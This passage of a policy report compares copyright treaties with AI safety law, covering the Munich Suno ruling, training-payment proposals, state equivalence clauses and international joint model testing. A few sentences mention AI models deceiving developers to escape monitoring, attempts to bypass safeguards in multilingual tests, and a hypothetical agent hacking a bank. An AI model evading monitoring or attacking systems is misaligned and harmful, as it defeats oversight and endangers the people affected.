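GEMA also sued Suno for copying the songs during training in the United States. A German court would normally hear only claims about infringement in Germany. But a German statute lets a collecting society bring all its claims against the same infringer in one court, and the Munich judges read this to include claims about infringement abroad, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *German Court Decides U.S. Copyright Claims*.

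The judges then applied American law to the copying in the United States. In 31 of the judgment's 137 pages, they discussed both *Bartz* and *Kadrey* and found that all four fair use factors weighed against Suno. They gave weight to the outputs' resemblance to the songs and to the fact that Suno had bypassed YouTube's copy protection to obtain the songs. The court ordered Suno to stop copying the six songs for training in the United States and to stop offering the model in Germany, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*.

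ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Throwing comity to the wind* (2026) accuses the Munich court of disregarding comity, the respect courts customarily show other countries' legal systems. The German court ruled on how fair use applies to an American company's training before American judges had settled the question. However, it judged the copying in America by American law, as territoriality requires, rather than by German law.

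The delegates at Berne in 1884 favoured national treatment partly because it spared judges from learning foreign law. The Munich judges learned the foreign law without an expert witness, with help from a specialist library in the same city. Few courts have such a library nearby. The German statute also covers only collecting societies, so an individual songwriter probably could not bring the same claim. The judgment was not final when SKW Schwarz described it in August.

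### The AI Act and training outside Europe

Article 53(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, particularly for respecting opt-outs. According to Recital 106, part of the Act's introductory explanation, this applies wherever the model was trained. The aim is to stop companies from gaining an advantage by training under weaker rules.

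Copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais argues that the recital creates more confusion than clarity, according to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025). If a company trains a model in Texas, American law governs the copying, even if the company later sells the model in Paris. The recital cannot change that, because a recital can only help interpret the binding articles.

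One can also read Article 53 as a condition for selling in Europe. Countries often require imported goods to meet production standards without claiming that their criminal law applies in the foreign factory. On this reading, the copying in Texas infringes no European copyright, but a company that ignored European opt-outs there is not allowed to sell the model in the EU. This avoids most of the conflict with territoriality but gives authors less, because the Act does not give them damages. The European Commission can instead fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

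Complying with the AI Act does not excuse copyright infringement. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the Munich court noted in *Suno* that neither the Act's duties nor the EU's voluntary code of practice creates a copyright exception.

In a non-binding resolution on 10 March 2026, the European Parliament called for EU copyright law to cover every generative model on the EU market, wherever the developer trained it, and for fair payment to copyright owners. The Commission had not proposed such a law when its copyright consultation, which included generative AI, closed in November.

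If many countries extended their copyright laws in this way, a developer could train a model for worldwide sale only on works that all of those laws allowed it to use. The strictest country would in effect set the rule, unless companies trained separate models for separate markets. Article 53 already has a milder version of this effect, because a company with one model for all markets has to respect European opt-outs throughout training, including those by American and Japanese owners.

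### Who would receive a new payment

Some governments are considering making AI developers pay copyright holders for the use of their work in training. As with the library royalty, a country that imports most of its books and music would send much of the money abroad.

Suppose developers would owe $100 million a year if a country's law covered every work they used. They would owe $10 million of this to domestic owners, $5 million to owners in countries with an equivalent law, and $85 million to other foreign owners.

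| Rule | Domestic owners | Owners in countries with an equivalent law | Other foreign owners | Developers pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National treatment | 10 | 5 | 85 | 100 |
| Material reciprocity, no charge for excluded works | 10 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| Material reciprocity, fixed fund | 66.7 | 33.3 | 0 | 100 |

*Millions of dollars a year.*

Under the second rule, developers keep the $85 million, just as Irish record producers kept the American performers' share before *RAAP*. Under the third rule, the money goes to the remaining owners, who receive almost seven times as much as under national treatment. Domestic authors and foreign developers can therefore both support reciprocity, but the authors would prefer the third rule and the developers the second.

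Brazil's Senate chose the second rule when it passed Bill 2338/2023 in December 2024. Article 65 would require developers to pay for the protected works they use in training, and owners could negotiate individually or through collecting societies. Payment could be claimed by owners who are Brazilian or live in Brazil, and by people who live in a country that protects Brazilians' rights on terms equivalent to the article's. The bill forbids charging for anyone else's works.

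Few countries would qualify at first. The EU requires an opt-out but no payment for training, and Japan and Singapore require neither. An American author would also receive nothing, since fair use requires no payment when it applies. Equivalence would be difficult to judge if another country paid authors through a public fund while Brazil relied on negotiation.

The condition would also give developers a reason to train on fewer Brazilian works, which Brazilian authors may not like. A developer would pay for a Brazilian novel but could use an American one for free. American authors in the nineteenth century made a similar complaint about free British novels, although Khan's regressions did not support it.

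The Senate text also lets owners prohibit the use of their works for AI, except for research and similar purposes. A foreign owner could therefore refuse permission until a developer offered money, unless courts decided that the ban on charging also covered such contracts. The Chamber of Deputies took up the bill after the Senate, and a later draft there reportedly adds an opt-out. If the opt-out replaced the payment, the reciprocity condition would have no payments to restrict. If the Chamber kept both, foreign owners might still be able to refuse the use of their works but not collect the payment. Any amended text would have to go back to the Senate.

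In December 2025 a committee of India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a mandatory licence. Developers could train on any work they had lawful access to, and owners could not refuse. Once a developer earned money from a model, it would owe a percentage of the model's worldwide revenue. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, and a single central body would collect the money and pass it on through organizations for each type of work. The technology industry association Nasscom dissented and preferred an exception with an opt-out.

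Indian law already extends copyright to works from other Berne countries, so foreign owners would probably share in the new payment unless Parliament excluded them. The government also has an older power to withdraw protection from foreign authors whose country does not adequately protect Indian works. Using it would go further than Brazil's clause, because those authors would lose their copyright in India as well as the new payment.

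Under the Indian proposal, owners who don't belong to a participating organization would have to register their works to receive royalties. This could exclude many foreign authors in practice. It might also conflict with Berne's ban on formalities, if the royalty is a right that the Convention covers.

If a developer is charged a share of its worldwide revenue, the amount it owes doesn't depend on where the training took place. But if ten countries each charged 2 percent, the developer would pay 20 percent of its worldwide revenue. India could avoid adding to such a total by charging only for revenue earned in India, much as collecting societies charge only for their own territory.

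### Does national treatment cover the payment?

The argument for paying all foreigners begins with Article 5(1) of the Berne Convention, which extends national treatment to rights that a country creates later. Training involves copying, and Berne guarantees authors control over copying "in any manner or form". If a law replaces an author's power to refuse with a payment, the payment compensates for that right. The Convention names the subjects on which countries can require reciprocity, such as the resale royalty, and AI training is not one of them. The most-favoured-nation rule in TRIPS would also generally stop Brazil from paying Indian authors while excluding Americans.

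The other side argues that a country can create the payment as a new right outside copyright, as the United States did for chip designs in 1984 and the EU did for databases. Several countries also keep their library royalties outside copyright. Denmark pays its royalty for books in Danish, which benefits mainly Danish authors without mentioning nationality. Governments have also long disagreed about the levies on blank tapes and recording devices that compensate owners for private copying. A country that considers training to be analysis, and not a use of the works' expression, could say that authors never had a right to refuse and that it is free to choose whom it rewards.

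The case for reciprocity is somewhat stronger for performers and record producers, because TRIPS requires equal treatment only for the rights it provides. But those rights include control over copying a recording, so the dispute still depends on whether the payment compensates for copying.

Whether Berne covers a payment should depend more on the payment's purpose and design than on its name. A general tax on AI companies that funded grants for local writers would probably fall outside Berne, since no writer would be paid for the use of a particular work. Brazil's payment is harder to defend because developers would owe it to copyright owners for using their works. A tax would therefore be legally safer for an importing country that wants to keep the money at home, but authors would lose their direct claim and have to compete for grants.

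### The three-step test

A country also has to show that its exception for training passes the three-step test. The exception must be limited to a special case, must not conflict with normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the owner. The WTO panel ruling on music played in American bars is the best available guide to how a tribunal would apply the test.

Whether training is a "special case" depends on whether one looks at its purpose or its scale. The purpose is fairly specific, since developers want the patterns in the works and do not offer the works to readers. But an exception that covers nearly everything on the internet is not narrow. The WTO panel rejected the American exemption partly because it covered about 70 percent of restaurants, and the European exception could reach an even larger share of published works.

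The second condition is probably the hardest to meet. The panel counted markets that owners could plausibly develop, and Szpunar accepted that a market for training licences already exists. Owners can argue that free training competes directly with this market. Developers reply that this argument is circular, because they would have no reason to buy a licence if the law clearly allowed free training. Szpunar also thought negotiating with each owner would be very expensive, so for many works an exception might displace very few sales. Schrepel counts 34 statements about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source, so another tribunal with better evidence could reach a different conclusion.

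*Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* argues that courts should also consider whether AI outputs substitute for the original works. This resembles Chhabria's concern about a flood of competing books. A court that accepted this reasoning would have to decide whether competition from new works, which copyright normally allows, becomes harmful because an AI model was trained on the old ones.

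The European opt-out helps meet the third condition because an owner who expects harm can refuse. Singapore's exception is more open to challenge because owners cannot refuse. Japan's statute already excludes uses that unreasonably harm the owner, although much depends on how strictly its courts apply this exclusion. A payment such as India's would also reduce the harm, but it might not be enough to justify an exception that conflicts with normal exploitation.

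Szpunar concluded that the three-step test did not require a narrower reading of the EU exception. That seems defensible as long as opt-outs work and developers respect them. One could also object that an opt-out is a formality, because authors lose control unless they add a notice. The best answer is that copyright exists without the notice, which only limits an exception, though that distinction may matter little to an author who never learned about robots.txt.

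Governments have little reason to settle these questions at the WTO. If the EU challenged Singapore's exception, the panel's reasoning could later be used against the EU's own exception. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* also warns of the opposite risk, that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which large foreign companies would sell AI as a service and authors might still not receive a fair share.

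### Licences from collecting societies

Some collecting societies have begun to sell licences without waiting for new laws. GEMA presented its licensing model in September 2024. Under the model, a company would pay GEMA 30 percent of its net income from generating music, with a minimum payment, and a further share when people use the generated music elsewhere. A service with 10 million euros of net income would owe 3 million before any later uses. GEMA sued OpenAI about two months after presenting the model, and Suno on 21 January 2025, so apparently neither company had accepted the offer.

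Sweden's STIM introduced its licence in September 2025. Developers pay fees and a share of their revenue, and they must use technology from an outside company that tries to trace which songs influenced an output. The first licensee was Songfox, a small Stockholm company that lets customers create songs. This showed that a start-up could work under such a licence, but it did little to test whether the largest developers would accept the price.

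Each song may also earn little once a collecting society divides the money. If GEMA split 3 million euros equally among 3 million songs, each would earn one euro. Tracing each song's influence could direct more money to the most influential songs, but only if the technology measures influence reliably. Songwriters would have no simple way to check the measurements.

The societies' existing contracts divide licensing by territory, which does not suit AI training well. A developer may copy a Swedish song once, in Texas, and then earn money from the model in a hundred countries. If every society asked for 30 percent of the same worldwide income, four of them would together demand more than the developer earned. The societies would have to agree either to divide one fee according to whose songs the developer used or to charge only for income from their own countries.

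The threat to withdraw songs helped hold the societies' network together, but it is also weaker for AI training, because a developer in Japan may be able to train on the songs without a licence. The societies can still sell what an exception does not provide, such as clean recordings, accurate data about songs, and permission for outputs that resemble a particular work. In Germany they can also offer protection from lawsuits, which will be worth more if the Munich rulings are upheld on appeal.

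## How AI safety laws recognize one another's requirements

A novelist who publishes in one Berne country is protected in all the others, but a developer that complies with California's AI safety law gains no legal status in the EU or even in New York by doing so. No treaty obliges governments to accept each other's AI safety rules, so recognition depends on each legislature's own statutes. Three American states have passed equivalence clauses, and the EU has a provision on foreign assessment bodies. As of December 2026, no government appears to have used any of these provisions. Voluntary reporting, certificates and joint tests have progressed further, but none replaces a legal duty.

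### Equivalence clauses in three states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, as well as cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers can follow instead. The federal rule must aim to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, and its reporting requirements must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. It doesn't have to require developers to report to California.

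A developer must then declare to the office that it intends to rely on the federal standard. Meeting the standard then counts as meeting California's reporting duty until the developer withdraws its declaration or the office revokes the designation, which it must do if the standard no longer qualifies.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same steps but different conditions.

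| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who designates a federal standard | Office of Emergency Services, if it chooses | An office in the Department of Financial Services, if it chooses | Emergency Management Agency, which must do so |
| What must be equivalent | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, approach to catastrophic risk, independent audits |
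| State duties the standard can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, but the state receives copies | Incident reporting, safety framework and audits |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The Illinois entry for replaceable duties follows Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). The statute treats a developer as complying with "this Act" to the extent that it meets the federal standard, which leaves some doubt about whether meeting that standard replaces duties such as registration. The state's agency "shall" designate at least one federal standard, but a standard qualifies only if it requires independent audits, so the agency has nothing to designate if no federal rule requires them.

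All three states treat a breach of the chosen federal standard as a breach of state law. For example, if a federal rule gave developers 24 hours to report an incident, a developer in New York that had chosen to follow it would break state law by reporting after 48 hours, even though New York's own deadline is 72 hours. The clauses can also make federal guidance binding. Guidance normally imposes no duty, but once a developer declares that it will follow a designated document, the state can penalize it for failing to do so.

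A single federal rule would not necessarily work in all three states.

| Possible federal rule | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report within 10 days, no audits | Could qualify | Too slow | Too slow, and no audits |
| Report within 48 hours, no audits | Could qualify | Could qualify | No audits |
| Report within 48 hours, with yearly independent audits | Could qualify | Could qualify | Could qualify |

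Even in the last row, state officials would decide whether the rule is close enough to their own. A federal agency that wanted its rule to replace all three states' rules would have to write it to meet the strictest state's requirements.

### No designations and no foreign rules

Congress has not passed a general AI law that the states could designate as an alternative. California's incident-reporting page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, directs developers to a portal and lists no federal alternative. The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until 1 January 2027.

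Morrison Foerster suggests a reason for passing the clauses anyway. If Congress regulates frontier models, a court might decide that the federal law implicitly displaces conflicting state laws. A state that already lets companies comply by following the federal rule can argue that there is no conflict. On this view, legislators wrote the clauses mainly to protect their laws from Congress, which would explain why all three accept only federal standards, not foreign laws or those of other states.

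In August 2025, OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* asked California to take a more open approach and treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can use this voluntary code to show that they meet the AI Act. OpenAI, which had signed it, also wanted credit for safety agreements with federal agencies. The legislature passed SB 53 the following month without either option. The weakness of OpenAI's proposal was that a developer who signs the code has only promised to comply. The clause that California adopted requires a developer to meet the other standard.

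A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have recognized foreign requirements. As introduced, it protected developers from liability for disasters they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer with a similar protocol could qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice. Complying with another state's similar framework would also have counted. But because recognition would have shielded developers from liability, people harmed in Illinois would have borne the losses if European supervision failed.

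Foreign standards can still influence California's law indirectly. Each year, starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions that determine which developers the law covers. It must consider thresholds in international standards but give priority to a federal definition that suits the law's purposes. All three states cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, while the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumed that a model posed systemic risk above 10²⁵. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore face the stricter European duties but fall outside all three state laws. California could close that gap by lowering its threshold, without recognizing European law.

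### New York copies California

The states have aligned their laws mainly by copying. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. The original version was stricter in some respects. It would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

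Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's RAISE Act unless legislators replaced its entire text with that of California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed on a version that used much of the Californian text and kept some of New York's provisions. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025, and on 27 March 2026 she signed the amendment that replaced it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

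The copying is easy to see. Both laws open by declaring that their state leads the world in AI "through companies large and small", and both list wildfire forecasting among AI's benefits. They define a catastrophic risk in nearly identical words, as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Both set the revenue threshold for large developers at $500 million.

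New York's law kept its 72-hour deadline and higher penalties for repeat violations, and it requires large developers to register. But it lost the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, and its maximum penalties fell by 90%. This is roughly the reverse of Rajec's account of copyright treaties, in which exporting countries gave up uniformity to get more protection.

Illinois then used many of the same definitions and added annual independent audits, which start in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have created a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their models in those states as well as everywhere else. That seems right for the largest companies. A developer can run one safety process for all three states, as long as it meets the shortest deadline and pays for the Illinois audit. It still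 has to report the same incident separately to each state.

In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York's office may pass incident reports to "other governmental entities", a phrase that could cover other states and perhaps foreign governments. The lists of permitted recipients in the California and Illinois laws are narrower and mention no foreign government.

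Copying laws required little trust between the states, because each enforces its own version. Governor Newsom also encouraged it by calling California's law a blueprint for other states when he signed it, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. But the three legislatures don't have to amend their laws together, and Illinois added its audits within months of New York's amendment.

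### Foreign assessors under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires some high-risk systems to pass an outside assessment before sale. Member states approve the assessors, called notified bodies, and report them to the European Commission. Article 39 lets bodies established outside the EU do this work if their country has an agreement with the EU. They must meet the same requirements as EU bodies, including independence and competence, or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

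The EU already has mutual recognition agreements for other products with countries including Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States. None appears to cover the AI Act yet. There has been little urgency because the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027.

Article 39 would also affect fewer companies than its wording suggests. The AI Act lets providers assess most high-risk systems themselves, including tools for sorting job applications. It requires outside assessors mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need them, such as many medical devices. Article 39 doesn't apply to general-purpose models, which the Commission supervises directly.

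For those models, the AI Act has no equivalence clause comparable to California's. A developer that does not follow the code of practice can show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. An American company could therefore submit the framework it wrote for SB 53 as evidence, but the Commission would judge it against European duties, and Californian approval would not be enough to show compliance.

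### Accepting a test without accepting the rule

An agreement under Article 39 would let a Japanese assessor check a product against European law, but complying with Japanese law still wouldn't be enough to sell the product in Europe. Accepting another country's assessors and accepting its rules both count as mutual recognition, but they require different kinds of trust.

Suppose country A requires a model to refuse at least 99 percent of dangerous requests about biology, while country B requires 95 percent. A laboratory in B finds that a model refuses 97 percent.

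| What A accepts from B | Second test in A? | Can the developer sell the model in A? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Only if it reaches 99% in A's test |
| B's test results | No | No, because 97% is below A's limit |
| B's rule | No | Yes, because it meets B's limit |

A only has to trust the laboratory to accept B's test results, but to accept B's rule it must also tolerate up to five times as many harmful answers as its own law allows. Accepting only the results is easier for a government to defend to its voters, and it still saves developers the cost of a second test. The American equivalence clauses go further by accepting another rule, but they limit the risk by requiring that rule to be at least roughly as strict.

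Accepting another country's test results can be difficult too. A 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States allowed American bodies to assess telecommunications equipment against European requirements, and European bodies to assess it against American ones. The agreement's section on electrical safety achieved little, largely because the American workplace safety agency kept its own system for approving laboratories.

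Two competent laboratories can also get different results when they test the same AI model. If each uses its own random sample of *n* prompts and the model refuses a share *p* of all such prompts, the two results will differ by less than about 1.96√(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) 95 percent of the time. With 1,000 prompts and a refusal rate of 97 percent, that is 1.5 percentage points, so chance alone could make a model pass in one country and fail in another. The laboratories might also use different instructions, give the model different tools, or disagree about what counts as a refusal.

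*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) examines earlier attempts to align rules and technical systems in nanotechnology, environmental data, telecommunications and the internet. Two of its four lessons are to agree on definitions and measurements early and to build trust through verification. Governments have started work on measurements for AI, but not through their laws.

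### What the joint tests found

In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched an international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that study and test advanced models. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. A year later the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has no power over developers.

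The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a first joint exercise for the launch, more to try out testing methods than to assess the model's safety. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone could download, on academic knowledge, on questions in several languages, and on whether it gave answers that a supplied text did not support.

Singapore led a larger exercise in 2025 with eight other members. They gave two downloadable models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Another AI model graded the answers, and human speakers of each language checked them.

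Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and the gap varied with the language and the type of harm. How often the automatic grader disagreed with the human reviewers also varied. A test in English may be weak evidence of how safe a model is for users in Nairobi, so a country that accepted foreign results would need to check whether the foreign laboratory had tested in the country's own languages.

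A third exercise, also in 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. The participants focused on how to run such tests, not on ranking the models. An agent may fail a task because it lacks the ability, was allowed too few attempts, or encountered a fault in the test software. The testers therefore had to read records of what the agents did as well as count their successes.

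These exercises helped show what a common test would have to specify, but no regulator has to accept their results. The United States took part in the first exercise but not the next two, and China does not belong to the network, so the two countries with the most advanced developers were absent from most of this work. Testing was also easier because the models were downloadable and each laboratory could run its own copy. To test a closed model, institutes in ten countries would need the developer's cooperation or would have to rely on whichever institute had access.

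### Certificates for company management

Private certification already operates across borders. ISO/IEC 42001, which the two main international standards bodies published in December 2023, requires an organization to assign responsibilities for its AI systems, assess risks, keep records and correct problems. A certification company audits the organization and issues a certificate. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025.

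A customer in another country may know nothing about the certification company. National accreditation bodies therefore check the certifiers, and international networks of these bodies check one another. If a body in such a network has accredited a Canadian certifier, a Japanese customer has reason to trust that certifier's certificate. The system resembles the collecting societies' contracts, but an accreditation body needs only one agreement with the network instead of one with every other member.

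An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has a process for managing risk, not that its model is safe. Wasi and colleagues point out that management standards such as ISO 27001, the older standard for information security, cover what a company does, while AI rules also have to cover what a model does. Two companies could hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates while accepting very different levels of risk.

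Lawmakers have given such standards a limited role. Under Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, a company can defend itself by showing that it followed a US government risk framework or another "nationally or internationally recognized" one, which could include ISO/IEC 42001. Colorado's 2024 law named the ISO standard as one basis for a company's risk management programme, but legislators have since replaced that law. In Europe, the standards bodies decided to write a separate quality management standard for the AI Act. The Act aims to protect people's health, safety and rights, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 largely lets each organization set its own goals.

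### The G7's public questionnaire

In 2023 the G7 countries, led by Japan, began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, opened a reporting framework based on the code. Companies answer the same questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes their answers. A May 2026 revision made the questionnaire easier for smaller organizations and covered companies that build on or use other developers' models.

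*Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) describes how CeSIA, a French AI safety organization, compared the new version of the questionnaire with European duties. CeSIA found that 80 percent of the questions concerned matters covered by the AI Act or its code of practice. Of those, 58 percent aligned strongly or partially with the European requirements. Overall, about 46 percent of the questions aligned at least partially, 34 percent covered the same subjects with little alignment, and 20 percent had no European counterpart.

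These figures suggest that a company can reuse much of its European paperwork when it fills in the questionnaire, as Ségerie and Salter argue. They do not show that completing the questionnaire would meet most of the AI Act's requirements, because CeSIA measured how much of the questionnaire European rules cover. A short questionnaire could overlap almost completely with the Act and still leave out most of its duties. A company that has answered every question still has to prove to the Commission that it complies with European law.

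The framework also has no regulator to check the answers or penalize false ones. It is probably most useful for letting governments and researchers compare companies' answers to the same questions. If several countries later wrote those questions into their own laws, developers could prepare one set of answers for all of them.

### Whether other countries could enforce the rules

A government that relies on another country's safety rules also relies on its inspectors, incident reports and penalties. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, assessed how well 24 countries were prepared to govern the most capable AI. It scored them on 22 indicators in six areas, using public information up to 31 August 2026. The conference is an international organization based in Beijing, and the study's leaders came from two Beijing institutions and the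 University of Cambridge.

Most countries did fairly well on institutions and organization but worse on safety testing, verifying compliance, and holding companies accountable. Fewer than 30 percent (at most seven of the 24) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The same was true of controls on deploying AI systems.

The finding on incidents matters most for equivalence clauses, because all three American states require an alternative standard to have comparable incident reporting. If the states extended these clauses to foreign laws, few of the 24 countries would probably qualify. This estimate is rough because public documents can miss arrangements that governments keep confidential. They can also make a country look better prepared than it is by listing an agency that has no staff.

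The study recommends that countries coordinate safety tests so that the results are comparable and open to review, and that they find ways to check whether developers keep their commitments. It does not propose that countries accept one another's approvals. It also warns against treating its scores as a ranking, so a government could not simply use them as a list of countries to trust.

Enforcement is new even where the laws are detailed. On 17 November 2026, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Another government judging New York's enforcement would have no record to examine until at least 2027.

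### Do companies apply European rules everywhere?

Governments would have less need to recognize each other's rules if companies chose to follow the strictest ones worldwide. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect in 2012. A company obeys EU law to keep its European customers, then follows the same rules elsewhere because running two systems would cost more.

A company has a financial reason to follow the European rule worldwide only if keeping a separate version for Europe would cost more each year than the expenses and lost sales from applying the rule elsewhere. Once a developer has tested a new model for dangerous abilities to satisfy the EU, extending the result to American users costs almost nothing, because they use the same model. But the AI Act bans most software that infers employees' emotions at work. If a company earned 50 million dollars a year from such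 software outside Europe and could block European customers for 1 million, it would keep selling the software elsewhere.

On this reasoning, the effect should be strongest for training, testing and published documents, and weakest for features that a company can switch off by country. Some evidence is consistent with this. Most of the leading American developers signed the EU's code of practice in the summer of 2025. OpenAI also wrote to Governor Newsom asking to use the same commitments in California, which suggests that it did not plan to run separate safety systems.

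Meta refused to sign the code, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, did not give people and companies based in the EU rights to the multimodal versions, which handle images as well as text. Meta was therefore willing to treat the EU differently from its other markets. The licence is better evidence of how Meta responds to European regulation in general than to the AI Act, because Meta had earlier blamed uncertainty over data protection law for a similar decision.

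A company whose safety framework matches the European code has not necessarily changed anything because of it. Anthropic published a framework for managing catastrophic risks in September 2023 and OpenAI published one that December, well before the EU completed its code in July 2025. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, which European and Californian officials both turned into rules. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI's 2026 governance framework describes how the company handles risks as California's law defines them. This suggests that California's wording now matters to developers as well as the EU's.

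Stronger evidence of the AI Act's influence abroad would be a safety measure that developers adopted only after the EU required it and then applied in every country. Much of the Act cannot yet provide such evidence because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Wasi and colleagues credit ISO 27001 with turning the EU's data protection law into practical steps that companies worldwide could follow. The AI Act has lacked a comparable set of finished standards, which probably weakens its influence abroad for now.

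Foreign governments normally cannot enforce a practice that a developer voluntarily adopts worldwide. California is a partial exception because SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow their own published frameworks or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer writes a European test into its framework for all its models, California's attorney general can penalize it for skipping that test, even though California has never recognized European law. The developer can remove the test, but it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

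## Whether the copyright record applies to AI safety

The Berne Convention grew from ten members to 182 without an authority that could give them orders, so it could be a useful model for AI safety rules. Researchers who design such rules, however, have mostly drawn on other fields. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) draws on aviation, shipping and efforts against money laundering. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) also considers nuclear inspection, climate science and vaccine funding. Applying copyright's history to AI safety is therefore mostly inference, and it may be wrong because the two subjects differ in several ways.

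### Who gains from a safety rule

Copyright treaties give rights to foreigners, and authors campaigned for them because they expected royalties. Safety laws instead impose duties on companies. Nobody is paid when the chance of a disaster falls slightly, so these laws have no comparable lobby.

The difference between granting rights and imposing duties is partly a matter of description, because an author's copyright also restricts printers. When France protected British novels in 1852, Parisian reprint houses lost the business of reprinting them. Safety laws also protect people, and a treaty could extend national treatment to the people they protect, so that each country treated harm its developers caused abroad like harm at home. According to allAfrica (2026), Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed in November 2026 that a frontier developer should pay if one of its AI agents hacked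 a bank in her country. American judges can dismiss such a case if they think a foreign court would be more convenient, and they do so more readily when the plaintiff is foreign. A treaty could remove that disadvantage for foreign plaintiffs without changing what developers owe to victims at home.

Reciprocity is harder to transfer to AI safety. A government that withheld copyright from foreigners gave its own readers cheap books in the meantime. Withholding safety rules because another country had none would expose a government's own people to more risk, so a threat to do so would not be credible. Members of a reciprocal safety treaty need something else to withhold, such as market access, advanced chips or warnings about incidents.

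The countries with bargaining power also have different interests in AI safety than they had in copyright. Countries that exported books and films wanted stronger copyright, and they could offer importers access to large markets in return. Countries that export AI would pay most of the cost of safety rules, because the developers are based there. A country like Barbados shares the risk but has little to offer them. The strongest trading powers wanted TRIPS, so its success is weak evidence that trade pressure would spread safety rules.

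Exporting countries have some reasons to want rules. Their own citizens face the same accidents, and a developer that already pays for careful testing benefits if its rivals must pay too. The industry is divided on this. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

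### Breaches that nobody sees

A skipped safety test is harder to detect than a foreign reprint was. In the 1830s a British publisher could find a Paris reprint of its book in a shop, but a developer skips a safety test inside its own offices, and the people this endangers don't know they are at risk.

The threat of lawsuits may not deter companies from risking an accident either. Suppose an accident would do a trillion dollars of damage, has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and would be the fault of a company worth 50 billion dollars. The expected damage is 10 billion dollars a year, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected liability is 0.5 billion a year. If it worried only about lawsuits, it would spend at most 0.5 billion a year to prevent 10 billion in expected damage. By contrast, copyright infringers can usually pay for most of the harm they do.

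But copying can also be hidden. Bourget could not listen in every café, and Getty could not show that anyone had trained the image generator in Britain. Collecting societies made venues buy a licence in advance, so inspectors only had to find the venues without one. Trager and colleagues propose something similar for computing. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a licence, could not serve unlicensed AI companies, and would have to report customers who trained frontier models.

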